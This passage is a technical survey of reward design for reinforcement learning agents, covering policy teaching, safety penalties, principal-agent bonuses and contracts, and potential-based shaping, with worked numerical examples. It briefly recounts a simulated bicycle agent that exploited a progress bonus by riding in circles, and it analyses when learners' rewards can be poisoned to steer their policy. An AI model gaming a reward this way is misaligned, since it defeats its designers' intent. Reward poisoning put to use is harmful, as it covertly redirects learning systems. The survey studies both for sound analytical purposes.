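If the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, the designer can treat each state separately and calculate the best design directly. Banihashem and colleagues proved that in this case, the admissible action that takes the smallest reward change to induce is the one with the highest original reward. Minimizing the reward change therefore never conflicts with maximizing performance, and λ has no effect on the choice.

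Their Theorem 2 gives the designed rewards. In each state, the designer finds a threshold x, cuts every competing reward above x down to x, and sets the reward of the chosen action to x + ε/μ, where μ is the frequency of visits to that state. Competing rewards below x stay as they are. The threshold solves

(sum of all the cuts) = x + ε/μ − (original reward of the chosen action).

The right-hand side is how much the chosen action's reward rises. The two sides must be equal because, if the cuts and rises were unbalanced, rebalancing them would reduce the total change as measured by Euclidean distance.

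With a single state, μ = 1. Let ε = 1 and suppose the designer forbids only a. The best allowed action is b, with an original reward of 6. If x lies between 3 and 10, only a needs a cut, and the equation is

10 − x = x + 1 − 6, so x = 7.5.

The designed rewards are 7.5 for a, 8.5 for b and 3 for c. Two rewards change by 2.5 each, so the Euclidean distance between the original and designed rewards is √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.54.

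If the designer insists on c, the same method gives the earlier design again. With a threshold x of at least 6, b needs no cut, so 10 − x = x + 1 − 3 and x = 6. The new rewards are 6, 6 and 7, a Euclidean distance of 5.66 from the original ones.

Penalising only a, which would be many people's first idea for keeping an agent away from it, takes a larger change than the balanced design when change is measured by Euclidean distance. To fall 1 below b, the reward for a has to drop from 10 to 5, a distance of 5, compared with 3.54 for the balanced design. The difference arises because Euclidean distance gives one large change more weight than two smaller ones with the same total. If the designer added up the absolute changes instead, both designs would total 5. The ranking of designs therefore depends on how the designer measures the size of a change, and Euclidean distance is a convention that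 may not match what a change actually costs.

### Bounds and a local search

In most environments an action does affect the next state, and there is no simple formula for the best design. Banihashem and colleagues instead give bounds on Φ, which is the cost of the design plus λ times the loss in score compared with the best unrestricted policy. Let Δ_score be the gap in score between the best policy and the best admissible one. Then

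(λ + (1 − γ)/2) × Δ_score ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/μ_min) × Δ_score + (ε/μ_min)√n.

The upper bound comes from forcing the best admissible policy. A second pair of bounds uses Q-values. For each admissible policy, find the visited state where its action has the largest shortfall in Q-value against the best action. The smallest such shortfall over all admissible policies is Δ_Q, and

(λμ_min + (1 − γ)/2) × Δ_Q ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + √|S|) × Δ_Q + (ε/μ_min)√n,

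where |S| is the number of states. An efficient algorithm called QGreedy finds Δ_Q and a policy that attains it, and forcing this policy gives the upper bound. In the three-action example with λ = 0 and only a forbidden, Δ_score and Δ_Q are both 4. Each pair of bounds then puts the cost between 0.2 and 5.73, and the true value is 3.54.

One of these two policies performs well and the other has a limited cost, but neither is chosen for both. The practical algorithm, Constrain&Optimize, searches for a compromise:

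1. Start with the best admissible policy and calculate the cost of forcing it.
2. Go through the states this policy visits, starting with those where its action has the largest shortfall in Q-value, since that action is likely to be expensive to force.
3. In the state under consideration, ban the current action. Find the best-performing policy that remains and calculate the cost of forcing it.
4. If cost minus λ times score has gone down, adopt the new policy, keep the ban and return to step 2. Otherwise lift the ban and try the next state.
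5. Stop when no single ban gives an improvement.

The search has to end because each improvement shrinks the set of remaining policies. It starts by forcing the best admissible policy, so its result is never worse than that. It can still miss the optimum, for example when an improvement requires banning two actions at once.

### Three grid worlds

Banihashem and colleagues compared four designs in three small navigation environments, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. Each design forces a different policy. The table gives cost minus λ times score for each design, so lower is better. The best unrestricted policy breaks the rules in all three environments and is included only for comparison.

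| Environment | Best policy (inadmissible) | Best admissible policy | QGreedy | Constrain&Optimize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.27 | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | −2.04 | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | −9.54 | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff environment, the agent earns 20 at the goal and −1 for any other step. The designer forbids all moves into the squares along the cliff edge. The best admissible policy takes a longer path that avoids the edge, and the local search finds nothing better. The QGreedy policy moves back and forth between the starting square and the one below it, so it stays away from the cliff but never reaches the goal. This shows the danger of choosing a target policy with little regard for performance.

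The action hacking environment has three goals, G1, G2 and G3, worth 50, 10 and 5. The designer suspects that someone may tamper with the action leading to G1 once the agent is in use, and so forbids that action. The best admissible policy leads to G2, but the local search selects one that leads to G3.

The reason is that when the agent tries to go right from a state next to the start, it moves up instead 20% of the time, which brings G1 within reach. An agent heading for G2 sometimes ends up there, and must then pass up a reward of 50 for its policy to be admissible. An agent heading for G3 never gets there, so its behaviour there is irrelevant. The designer mainly has to make up for the difference between G2 and G3, plus a 20% chance of G1.

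In a simplified version without discounting or a margin, going left earns 5. Going right earns 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leads to a fork, where the agent can take 50 or nothing. To make the agent go right but refuse the 50, the designer has to close a gap of 50 at the fork, which requires a reward change of size 50/√2, or about 35. To make it go left, the designer has to close the gap between 5 and the expected value of going right, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18. Spread over the three rewards, this requires a change of size about 10. The second change is smaller because the 50 is weighted by the 0.2 probability of reaching the fork, whereas the first change has to offset all of it.

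In the grass and mud environment, the agent earns 10 for each step on grass, but the designer wants to protect the lawn. Mud earns −2, ordinary squares −1 and either of two goals 50. The unrestricted agent crosses the grass on its way to one of the goals. The best admissible policy reaches the same goal by another path, while the local search sends the agent to the other goal. This second route earns less under the original reward but requires a smaller change to the rewards, and the objective falls from 9.46 to 7.92.

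Whether such a change of destination is acceptable depends on λ. At λ = 1, the designer treats one unit of Euclidean distance as equal to one unit of score, though there is no natural way to convert between the two. As λ rises, forcing the best admissible policy becomes more attractive because it has the highest score of the admissible options. Banihashem and colleagues varied both λ and ε and found that the local search kept its advantage over the other two admissible designs. However, the environments are tiny, and the one with grass and mud has only 24 states.

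### Imperfect agents and large penalties

These methods assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities and the original reward, that the states fit in a small table, and that the agent is close to optimal. Banihashem and colleagues say the main limitation of their algorithm is that the states must fit in a small table.

The margin protects against an agent that falls short of the best policy by less than ε, but not against one that keeps making larger mistakes. Suppose an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so it usually picks better actions but never stops picking worse ones. With rewards of 7.5, 8.5 and 3, it takes the forbidden action a about 27% of the time. To bring this below 1%, the designer needs a margin of about 4.6, which increases the size of the change to the rewards from 3.54 to 6.1.

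When the designer can only add incentives to the agent's own rewards, mistakes about those rewards have a similar effect. If the agent actually values a at 12, the same changes leave a at 9.5 and b at 8.5, so the agent still chooses a. The design with the smallest changes is vulnerable because it only just meets the required margin. Zhang and Parkes deal with unknown rewards by offering incentives and learning from how the agent responds.

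A large penalty for the forbidden behaviour is much more expensive by Euclidean distance, but the designer needs to know less to use it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) contains a calculation of how large the penalty has to be. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step. Suppose also that any unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C ever after. A safe action earns at least r_min for ever. The safe action is therefore better whenever

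C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1.9 per step is enough when disaster follows within ten steps. If disaster can take 50 steps, the penalty has to be about 193, because discounting reduces the weight of a distant disaster. To calculate the penalty, the designer needs to know how long the consequences of a mistake can take to appear, but doesn't need the full transition table.

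Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, let the agent estimate the penalty for itself. They study tasks without discounting that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, and they define a safe policy as one that makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending, and it is lower in noisier environments. They proved that an optimal policy is safe if the reward for an unsafe ending is below both r_min and

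(r_min − r_max) × D/C.

In their simplest example, each step gives a reward of −1, and the agent can reach an unsafe state in one step or the goal in two. If the unsafe ending has no extra penalty, the agent prefers it, because its total reward is −1 instead of −2. Here r_min = −1, r_max = 0, D = 2 and C = 1, so the formula gives −2. Any reward below −2 for the unsafe ending makes the goal the better choice.

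Calculating D and C exactly would require knowledge of every policy, so the agent uses an approximation. It tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty. The agent makes these estimates as part of ordinary learning, so it doesn't need a model of its environment. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot with continuous control of its speed and direction, which had to reach a goal without hitting hazards. The robot learned to do this, whereas agents trained with standard methods for constrained learning often hit hazards.

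They also measured the drawback of simply choosing a huge penalty. In a grid world with lava, large penalties made the agent take longer to learn, while small ones led to more failures. Their method addresses a narrower problem than admissible policy teaching. It penalises only states where the episode ends, and it doesn't search for the smallest overall change to the reward.

### Large environments

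When there are too many states for a table, a learner has to generalise across states, which can make it impossible to induce a target policy with only small changes to the rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear MDPs, where each state-action pair has a list of numerical features, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. A table is a special case in which every pair has its own feature.

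A convex program can determine whether a designer can steer a learner while keeping the growth of the total change to its rewards slower than the growth in the number of training episodes. The result applies to learners whose regret also grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The program finds the largest margin ε by which the target action can beat the others in every state the target policy visits. It limits the size of the reward parameters and leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged, so the designer makes no further changes once the learner has adopted the target policy. If the largest margin is positive, the designer can induce the policy with a total change that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise, for at least one standard learning algorithm, the total change grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

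Ma and colleagues' recipe always works in the tabular setting, but the margin can fail to be positive when the learner estimates rewards from features. Consider one state and two actions with a single feature, which is 1 for action a and 0.5 for action c. The learner assumes that the reward is θ times the feature. If θ = 0.6, then a earns 0.6 and c earns 0.3. The designer wants the learner to choose c, so it cuts the reward whenever the learner tries a. But each time the learner takes c and receives 0.3, it gets evidence that θ is 0.6 and that a is therefore worth 0.6, which leads it back to a. The designer could make c look better by making both rewards negative, but then it would have to alter the reward for c at every step.

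Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to standard reinforcement learning benchmarks that aren't linear. They trained a model to find features that made each environment approximately linear, then solved the program on those features. Environments that the test classed as vulnerable were markedly easier to manipulate than those it classed as robust. The theorem's guarantee applies only to the linear approximations, not to the original environments.

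The program also extends to a set of target policies, defined by a list of permitted actions in each state. This problem is close to admissible policy teaching. The extension works only if all the policies in the set visit the same states. Otherwise the designer has to solve the program separately for each policy, and the number of policies can again grow exponentially with the number of states.

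## Paying agents that have goals of their own

A designer who trains a program can raise or lower any of its rewards. An independent agent, such as a customer, a contractor or another company's software, already has its own reasons to prefer some actions, and the designer, here called the principal, can usually only add to them. This rules out the balanced designs that cut the reward for one action and raise the reward for another.

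Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, give the example of a navigation app. Drivers want the fastest route, but the company wants some of them to try little-used roads or pass shops that have paid for advertising. The company can offer drivers a coupon for taking one of these other routes, though it can't make the fastest route slower.

### A game with a leader and a follower

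Ben-Porat and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The principal and the agent share one environment, but each has its own reward function. The agent alone chooses the actions, over a fixed number of steps H and without discounting. The game has two moves:

1. The principal announces a bonus for each pair of state and action. No bonus can be negative, and all the bonuses together can't exceed a budget B.
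2. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected total of its own rewards plus the bonuses. If several policies tie, it picks the one that is best for the principal.

The principal's payoff is the expected total of its own rewards under the agent's policy. The principal gains nothing from unspent budget. A bonus counts in full against the budget even if the agent is unlikely to reach the state where it applies. Zhang and Parkes instead counted the payments the agent would collect.

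Suppose the agent in the earlier one-state example chooses once among its three actions, which are worth 10, 6 and 3 to it. The principal values the same actions at 0, 5 and 9.

| Action | Worth to the agent | Worth to the principal | Bonus needed | Worth to the principal minus the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

A bonus of 4 makes b as rewarding to the agent as a, and a bonus of 7 does the same for c. These bonuses are 1 lower than those in the earlier calculations, which included a safety margin. With a budget of 5, the principal can get the agent to choose b but not c. Increasing the budget to 6.9 doesn't change the principal's payoff, but increasing it to 7 raises the payoff from 5 to 9.

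The last column is for a principal that pays the bonus out of its own payoff instead of from a fixed budget. This principal would pay for c, which leaves it with 2, rather than b, which leaves it with 1. The agent gets a total of 10 in every row, so the smallest sufficient bonus leaves the agent no better off than it was without the principal.

### Why it is hard to spend a budget well

With one state, the principal can check each action in turn, but with many states it has to choose a combination of bonuses. Zhang and Parkes proved that this problem is NP-hard, and Ben-Porat and colleagues give a simple proof.

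Their proof uses an environment where the agent starts at one of N equally likely forks. At fork i, going right is worth nothing to either player, while going left costs the agent cᵢ and gives the principal vᵢ. The agent goes left only if the principal offers at least cᵢ there, so the principal must choose which forks to pay for. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag with a weight limit.

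For example, suppose the budget is 7 and there are three forks, with costs of 5, 4 and 3 and values of 8, 5 and 4. The first fork offers the most value per unit of cost. But if the principal buys it, the remaining 2 units are too few to buy another fork, and the total value is 8. Buying the other two forks uses the whole budget and gives a total of 9. With three forks the principal can try every combination, but each extra fork doubles the number of combinations.

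### Trees and deterministic processes

Ben-Porat and colleagues found two classes of environment where finding the best design is NP-hard but an efficient algorithm can get close to it.

One class consists of stochastic trees, in which chance can affect the next state but each state has only one predecessor. In a supply chain, for instance, the choice of raw materials leads to a set of manufacturing decisions, each of which leads to decisions about distribution. The algorithm for these trees, STAR, relies on the fact that the smallest bonuses that work leave the agent no better off at any state. Bonuses later in the tree therefore don't change how much the agent values getting there, so the bonus needed for an action is the gap between that action's Q-value and the Q-value of the agent's usual action, both calculated from the agent's original rewards. If the usual action has a Q-value of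 10 and another has 7, the principal must offer a bonus of 3 for the other action, whatever bonuses it plans to offer later.

STAR divides the budget into small units and works backwards from the ends of the tree:

1. For each action in a state and each possible amount of budget, find the best way to divide that budget among the states that may come next.
2. Add the principal's immediate reward for the action.
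3. Take the price of the action out of the budget, rounding up to a whole unit.
4. Record the best action for each amount of budget, then move up to the previous state.

At the root, the algorithm finds the best result for the full budget and traces back the bonuses that produce it. Because of the rounding, it needs slightly more money than an exact method would. For any small α, a budget of B(1 + α) is enough to give the principal at least the best payoff possible with B. The running-time bound grows with the fourth power of the number of states and the cube of 1/α.

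The other class consists of deterministic processes with a fixed number of steps. Several routes can lead to the same state, and STAR could assign that state a different budget for each route. But without chance, the agent's policy amounts to a single path, and a budget of B can induce a path if and only if the path's original value to the agent is within B of the value of the agent's best path.

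In one example, the agent's favourite path is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. A second path is worth 7 and 3.5, and a third is worth 6 and 5. The principal can move the agent to the second path with a budget of 1 and earn 3.5, or to the third with a budget of 2 and earn 5.

The algorithm for this class, DFAR, also works backwards. For each state it keeps a list of pairs, each giving the agent's total and the principal's total for one way of continuing. It drops any pair that another pair matches or beats on both totals. At the starting state, it picks the pair within the budget that is best for the principal.

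If all rewards are multiples of some small number ε, the lists stay short and the answer is exact. For other rewards, the algorithm rounds, so it needs a budget of B + Hε and may fall short of the best payoff by up to Hε. With five steps and ε = 0.01, the extra budget and the shortfall are each at most 0.05, compared with a maximum total reward of 5.

Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random environments, each with five layers of ten states and ten actions per state. Both players' rewards were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so with no budget the principal earned 2.5 on average, half the maximum. The researchers compared DFAR with an exhaustive search at each budget. DFAR did better than its guarantee, and its results approached the true optimum as ε shrank. The interests of real principals and agents may conflict more systematically than these random rewards did.

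### Ties, mistakes and a margin of safety

The smallest bonus that can work makes the desired action only as rewarding to the agent as its favourite, so the principal depends on the agent to break the tie in the principal's favour. In the three-action example, if the principal offers exactly 4 for b and the agent still chooses a, the principal gets 0 instead of 5.

Ben-Porat and colleagues suggest breaking ties by adding a tiny bonus to the actions the principal wants. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail when the principal has already spent its whole budget. In the paper's example, an agent on a small grid can collect 3 at one goal, or it can pass a marked square on the way to another goal worth 2. The principal has a budget of 1 to place on the marked square and earns 1 if the agent goes there. If it spends the full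 amount, the two routes tie at 3. The principal then earns 1 or 0 depending on which route the agent picks, and it has no budget left for a bonus to break the tie.

Their solution is to choose rewards away from the boundaries where the agent would switch policies. Each policy is optimal for the agent over a region of possible reward allocations, and on the edge of that region another policy is equally good. An allocation is an interior point if it can change slightly in any direction without leaving the region. Its margin is the largest total change, in any direction, that still keeps it in the region.

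With a budget of 5 in the three-action example, the principal can offer all 5 for b, making b worth 11 to the agent, compared with 10 for a. The agent still chooses b if it perceives the bonus as 4.2, or if a is really worth 10.8 to it. With a budget of exactly 7, the principal could offer 7 for c and hope to earn 9, but c would only tie with a, so any tie-break or error in a's favor would leave the principal with nothing. The safe choice is still b, which earns the principal 5, and c becomes safe only when the budget is above 7.

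Wu and colleagues proved a general version of this for a principal that earns 1 whenever the agent visits a state where the principal can place rewards. An interior solution with the best possible payoff exists if and only if the principal can achieve that payoff without using its whole budget. The proof doesn't apply to principals with other interests. For example, two routes may be equally good for the agent and lead to the same rewarded square, but the principal wants the agent to take a particular one. No reward on that square, however large, can make the agent prefer that route.

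An interior solution also helps when the agent doesn't always choose its best action. Suppose the agent in the three-action example chooses at random by the same exponential rule as in the earlier calculation. A bonus of 4 makes a and b equally likely, so the principal earns about 2.5 on average. A bonus of 5 raises the chance of b to 73% and the principal's average earnings to about 3.7.

For larger environments, Wu and colleagues let the agent trade some reward for randomness in its choices. A number τ sets the strength of this tendency, and a perfect optimiser has τ = 0. With an interior solution, the principal's payoff is at least

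(1 − 2τ ln|A| / (b(1 − γ))) × (payoff with a perfect agent),

where |A| is the number of actions and b is how much return the agent loses by using its second-best deterministic policy. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and b = 1, the principal keeps at least 97% of its payoff when τ = 0.001 and 72% when τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.1 the formula is negative and guarantees nothing.

Wu and colleagues' experiments use a computer security problem in which a defender places decoys in a network and an attacker can't tell them from real targets. The defender decides how attractive each decoy looks, with a total budget of 4, and earns 1 if the attacker attacks a decoy. The experiments compare an ordinary optimal design with the interior design that has the largest margin. The table gives the defender's payoff against the response that is worst for the defender among those within 0.001 of the attacker's best, and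 against an imperfect attacker with τ = 0.01.

| Environment | Payoff if all goes well | Worst near-best response, ordinary design | Worst near-best response, interior design | Imperfect attacker, ordinary design | Imperfect attacker, interior design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.107 | 0.379 | 0.335 | 0.429 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Attack graph | 0.655 | 0.247 | 0.654 | 0.446 | 0.655 |

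The two designs are equally good in all three environments if the attacker behaves as predicted, but the ordinary one does much worse in two of them if the attacker deviates slightly. The interior design's protection uses more of the budget. In the attack graph, it placed all 4 units of reward, while the ordinary design placed 1.2. This doesn't matter to a defender with a fixed budget, but a principal that could keep unused budget would have to weigh the protection against the extra reward it requires.

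### When the principal can't see the actions

So far the principal has paid for actions, which requires observing them. But an employer often sees only results, which depend partly on luck. Economists call this a hidden-action problem and study it through contracts, which specify a payment for each possible outcome.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its model with an agent that can choose whether to make an effort. Effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90%. A good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal, and a bad one is worth nothing. Payments can't be negative, so the principal can't fine the agent for a bad outcome.

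In a single round, if the principal pays x for a good outcome, the agent expects 0.9x − 0.8 with effort and 0.1x without, so effort is at least as good for the agent once x reaches 1. At x = 1, the principal pays 0.9 on average and keeps 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, compared with about 0.16 without a contract. If the principal could see the effort, it would pay only 0.8 and keep 0.6. The difference of 0.1 goes to the agent, which therefore gains from the contract, unlike the agents in the model of Ben-Porat and colleagues.

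The principal has to pay more for effort when outcomes are a noisier signal of it. If the agent produced a good outcome 60% of the time with effort and 40% of the time without it, the principal would have to pay 4 for a good outcome. It would then pay 2.4 on average for results worth 0.93, so it would do better to offer nothing.

Ivanov and colleagues study a Markov decision process in which the principal offers the agent a new contract at every step. The agent sees the contract and chooses an action, and the outcome determines both the payment and the next state. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the other's from every state onwards. This rules out empty threats, such as a plan to punish the agent later in a way that would also hurt the principal, though a principal that could commit to such a plan might earn more.

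Their algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best policy under the current contracts and finding the principal's best contracts given how the agent would respond. The first round settles the last step of the process, the second settles the step before it, and so on. A process with T steps takes at most T + 1 rounds.

When the players have to learn from experience, both calculations can use Q-learning. Small errors then matter for the same reason that ties do, since a contract that pays slightly too little can change the agent's action. Ivanov and colleagues show that small extra payments, which they call nudging, can protect the principal. Even without nudging, the learned contracts came within 1–2% of the best payoff in randomly generated decision trees. The recommended action was the best one in only about 90% of states, so the mistakes were probably in states that the agent rarely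 visited or that had little effect on the payoff.

Two other papers from 2024 give the principal more power to commit. In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, the agent bears the cost of each action and the principal collects the rewards from the environment. The principal commits to a policy for choosing contracts before the agent picks its own policy. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* studies hidden actions over a fixed number of steps and lets the principal commit to a policy that picks contracts at random.

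### Several agents and promises that cost nothing

When there are several agents, what one wants to do can depend on what the others do. A principal can use this to influence their behaviour by offering payments that it rarely or never has to make.

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first appeared in 2003) studies an outsider who can influence a game only by promising the players payments that depend on what they do. The outsider can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone, and the players must trust it to pay. The only assumption about how the players choose is that they avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy is at least as good whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. A promise is a k-implementation of an outcome if it makes that outcome the only one the players can reach without using dominated strategies,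 and costs the outsider at most k in total.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each.

Now the outsider promises each player 2.01 if both cooperate, and 1.01 to a player who cooperates alone. Each player then faces these payoffs:

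| The player's choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 2.01 = 5.01 | 0 + 1.01 = 1.01 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better in both columns, so both players cooperate. The outsider pays each player 2.01, or 4.02 in total, and never has to pay the 1.01. The promise of 1.01 is still necessary, because without it a player who expected the other to defect would defect too.

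Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the least an outsider must pay to bring about any single outcome is the sum, over all players, of the most that each could gain by switching while the others stay put. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who leaves joint cooperation gains 5 − 3 = 2, so the price is 2 + 2 = 4. Exactly 4 is enough because cooperation only has to tie with defection when the other player cooperates, as long as it does better when the other player defects.

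The price is zero when the desired outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by switching alone. For example, suppose two users choose between a fast server, worth 6 to a lone user, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a server halves its value to each user. The outsider wants them to use different servers, so it promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast one and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first user is now better off choosing the fast server, and the second the slow one. They choose different servers, so the outsider owes neither payment.

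These prices are for a single outcome chosen in advance. If the outsider would accept any of several outcomes, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given budget is enough. Similarly, in the single-agent problem, ruling out bad actions is harder than inducing one policy.

### Steering agents while they learn

The players in Monderer and Tennenholtz's model understand the promises and respond at once, but learning agents adjust over many rounds and may settle on a poor equilibrium when a better one exists. Potential-based shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning, does not change a game's equilibria, so the poor one remains.

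Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study how much payment it takes to steer agents with their own goals to a chosen equilibrium. They assume only that each agent's average regret shrinks towards zero over time, where regret is how much more the agent would have earned, payments included, by playing the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

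A fixed total budget isn't enough to guarantee that agents leave a bad equilibrium for good. Suppose two agents are in a bad equilibrium that neither can profitably leave on its own. Unless the principal offers one of them enough to leave, they can stay there indefinitely without regret. Zhang and colleagues construct agents that collect a sizeable payment from each such offer and then return to the bad equilibrium, until the budget runs out.

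The total therefore has to grow with the number of rounds, but the average payment per round can still shrink to zero. When each player makes a single choice per round and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the principal pays an agent that plays its part of the target equilibrium

- a small bonus α if everyone else does the same, or
- 1 + α if anyone else departs from it.

An agent that does anything else gets no payment. The larger payment compensates an agent for the others' mistakes, so playing its part is better by at least α, whatever the others do. As the agents learn this, mistakes become rare and the principal pays little more than α per round. With a smaller α, the principal pays less but the agents learn more slowly, so it chooses α to balance the two.

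If n agents each have total regret of at most R(T) over T rounds, the best balance sets α to √(4nR(T)/T). The average payment and the distance from the target are then both at most 2α. With two agents and R(T) = √T, 2α is 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and 0.057 after 100 million. Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

This works only for outcomes that are already equilibria. Joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma isn't one. An agent that kept cooperating for a payment of less than 2 per round would build up regret for not defecting, so the principal has to keep paying.

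Agents are harder to steer in games with several moves if the principal sees only what they do and not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang and colleagues show this with a version of the stag hunt, in which hunters do best if all of them pursue a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. When everyone is hunting hares, the principal can pay for attempts at a stag in two situations. One is common but also arises when everyone hunts stags, so the principal would have to keep paying forever. The other arises only when cooperation breaks down, but it is so rare that the payment has to be very large to have any effect. Any fixed limit on the size of a single payment is too low in a game with enough players. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, the principal can steer the agents again, but the guaranteed rate of progress is slower.

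Steering agents to an equilibrium was easier in experiments than in these worst cases. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on several standard games, with agents that learned by a common algorithm for games such as poker. The agents first played ten rounds without payments. After that, payments of at most 8 each were enough in most games to bring the agents to exactly the target equilibrium in a finite number of rounds.

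Ivanov and colleagues tested payments in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each coin of its own colour and 0.2 for each coin of the other colour. Their combined reward is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish agents take both kinds. The principal's objective was the highest combined reward for the smallest payments. It recommended an action to each agent and set the payments so that following the recommendation would be best for that agent whatever the other did, as in k-implementation.

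During training, the principal had access to the agents' estimates of their own future rewards. Ivanov and colleagues then tested the principal's policy on new agents that learned from scratch. The agents' combined reward stayed close to that of fully cooperative agents, and the payments were just over 30% of that combined reward. The new agents followed the principal's recommendations in 80–90% of states. They occasionally found slightly more profitable policies, but on average they gained almost nothing by deviating.

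For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues also gave the agents a constant share of the combined reward, with the same total spending. The combined reward was much lower because the constant share paid too much in some states and too little in others, where the agents went back to taking each other's coins. Even the targeted payments sometimes needed a safety margin, and on a smaller grid the method performed well only with a form of nudging.

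## Speeding up learning without changing the best policy

Learning can be extremely slow when a task gives no reward until the agent succeeds. Devidze analyses a corridor where the only reward is 20 steps to the right of the start, and proves that a simple learner needs at least 524,288 steps on average to find the best policy.

Rewarding progress can speed up learning, but it can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes an account of an early attempt by Randløv and Alstrøm to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

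Klassen gives a simplified version with a row of four squares and a goal worth 100. Each step that doesn't reach the goal earns −1. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forwards earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. The agent gains 1 each time it goes forwards and back, so without discounting it can earn more than 100 by never finishing. The bonus is only supposed to help the agent reach the original goal sooner, whereas some designers add bonuses to make an agent pursue a different goal.

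### Paying for changes in potential

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of bonus that avoids this problem in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the original reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ is a function chosen by the designer that assigns a number to each state. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or the original reward.

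To see why, suppose that the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps, only −Φ(s₀) + γ^T Φ(s_T) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the second term shrinks to zero as T grows. The new return is therefore the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

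The same argument works from any state, after any first action, and for any policy, so every Q-value in state s falls by Φ(s). A policy whose return was 1 below the best is still 1 below it, so the shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose two states have potentials Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Going from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and going back gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The return comes one step later, so its reward is discounted and the round trip totals 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. Staying in B gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 per step, so an agent that goes to B and stays there forever also gets a total of 9 − 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 0. If the designer instead gave a reward of 9 for going to B and 0 for leaving, an agent could go back and forth forever and get a total of 9/(1 − 0.81), or about 47.

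The bonuses cancel in the long run, but they still help because a learner gets the 9 immediately and doesn't have to wait for a distant reward to find out that B is promising.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus function without this form, there is an environment in which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) adapts this argument. Suppose an agent can reach its final state directly or through another state. Under potential-based shaping, both routes earn the same discounted total of bonuses. If a bonus function isn't potential-based, one can build an environment where the totals differ, say by 2 in favour of the detour. If the original reward for the direct route is higher by 1, that route is better without the bonuses, but the detour is better by 1 with them.

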